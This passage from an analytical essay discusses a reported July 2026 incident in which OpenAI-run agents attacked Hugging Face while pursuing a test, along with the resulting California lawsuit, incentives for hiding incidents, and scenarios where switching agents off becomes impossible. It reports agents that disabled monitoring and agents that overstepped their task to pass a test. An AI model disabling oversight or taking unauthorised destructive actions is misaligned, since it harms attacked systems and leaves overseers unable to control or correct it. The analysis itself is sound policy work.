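Even before the break-in, a few people had threatened or attacked those who build AI. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside its offices after a threat, reportedly from a man who had been involved with an anti-AI protest group. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The break-in therefore caused neither event, and two events are too few to show a trend.

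So far the conflict seems to have produced more correction than obstruction. OpenAI made its main technical changes before any court was involved, so the lawsuit didn't cause them. The lawsuit could matter more later if a court orders lasting changes or makes other companies expect to pay for similar failures.

The lawsuit could also discourage openness, because a company that publishes reports about its agents' misbehavior gives evidence to the people suing it. According to Boone, California uses OpenAI's own reports in its complaint, including one from October about agents that had disabled monitoring. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging future investigations, and that this affected some of their wording and redactions.

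If outsiders would discover one in five hidden incidents, hiding one saves a company money on average unless the penalty for a concealed incident is more than five times the penalty for a disclosed one. Liability can therefore discourage concealment only if the law punishes it far more harshly than the incident itself. OpenAI's disclosure in July is weak evidence that companies will report incidents voluntarily, because Hugging Face's investigation had already found traces of an OpenAI server and Hugging Face might well have worked out the rest.

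A simple check would be to compare how long AI companies take to disclose incidents before and after the California suit. If disclosures become slower or vaguer while outside researchers find just as many incidents, the conflict has started to keep failures from being fixed.

### What would have to change

The rest of this section is reasoning rather than a finding. The table compares the July incident with a hypothetical version that could become a social disaster.

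| | July 2026 | A more dangerous version |
|---|---|---|
| System attacked | A site for AI developers | An essential service with no manual fallback |
| Agents' aim | Passing a test | Something that requires lasting damage |
| Switching them off | One company ran them, and few people used the model | Millions rely on the model, or anyone can run a copy |
| Victim's defences | AI specialists with their own tools | A small organisation that doesn't notice for weeks |
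| Blame | OpenAI accepted responsibility within five days | People blame a rival country or group before anyone knows the truth |

The first change would not be enough by itself. In 2017 the WannaCry attack locked computers across England's health service, which had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. But staff went back to pen and paper, most services recovered within about a week, and there were no riots. This is what the normal-technology view would predict. The harm would have been much greater if the hospitals had lost the ability to work by hand.

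People worry too little about who gets blamed for an AI attack. For five days in July, the public knew that an AI system had attacked Hugging Face but not whose it was. The delay hardly mattered, because no government was looking for a reason to retaliate. If agents had disabled a power grid in a country on the edge of war, its leaders could easily have blamed an enemy and responded within five days. People might not have believed an AI company that later admitted responsibility. The same technical failure could cause both incidents, but the political confrontation would cause most of the extra deaths in the second.

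The ability to switch the agents off will probably be the first of these protections to weaken. AI companies are trying to sell agents that people rely on every day, and the more they succeed, the more disruption a sudden shutdown would cause. OpenAI also expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. If someone runs an open model on their own computers and it behaves like this, there may be no company that can shut it down.
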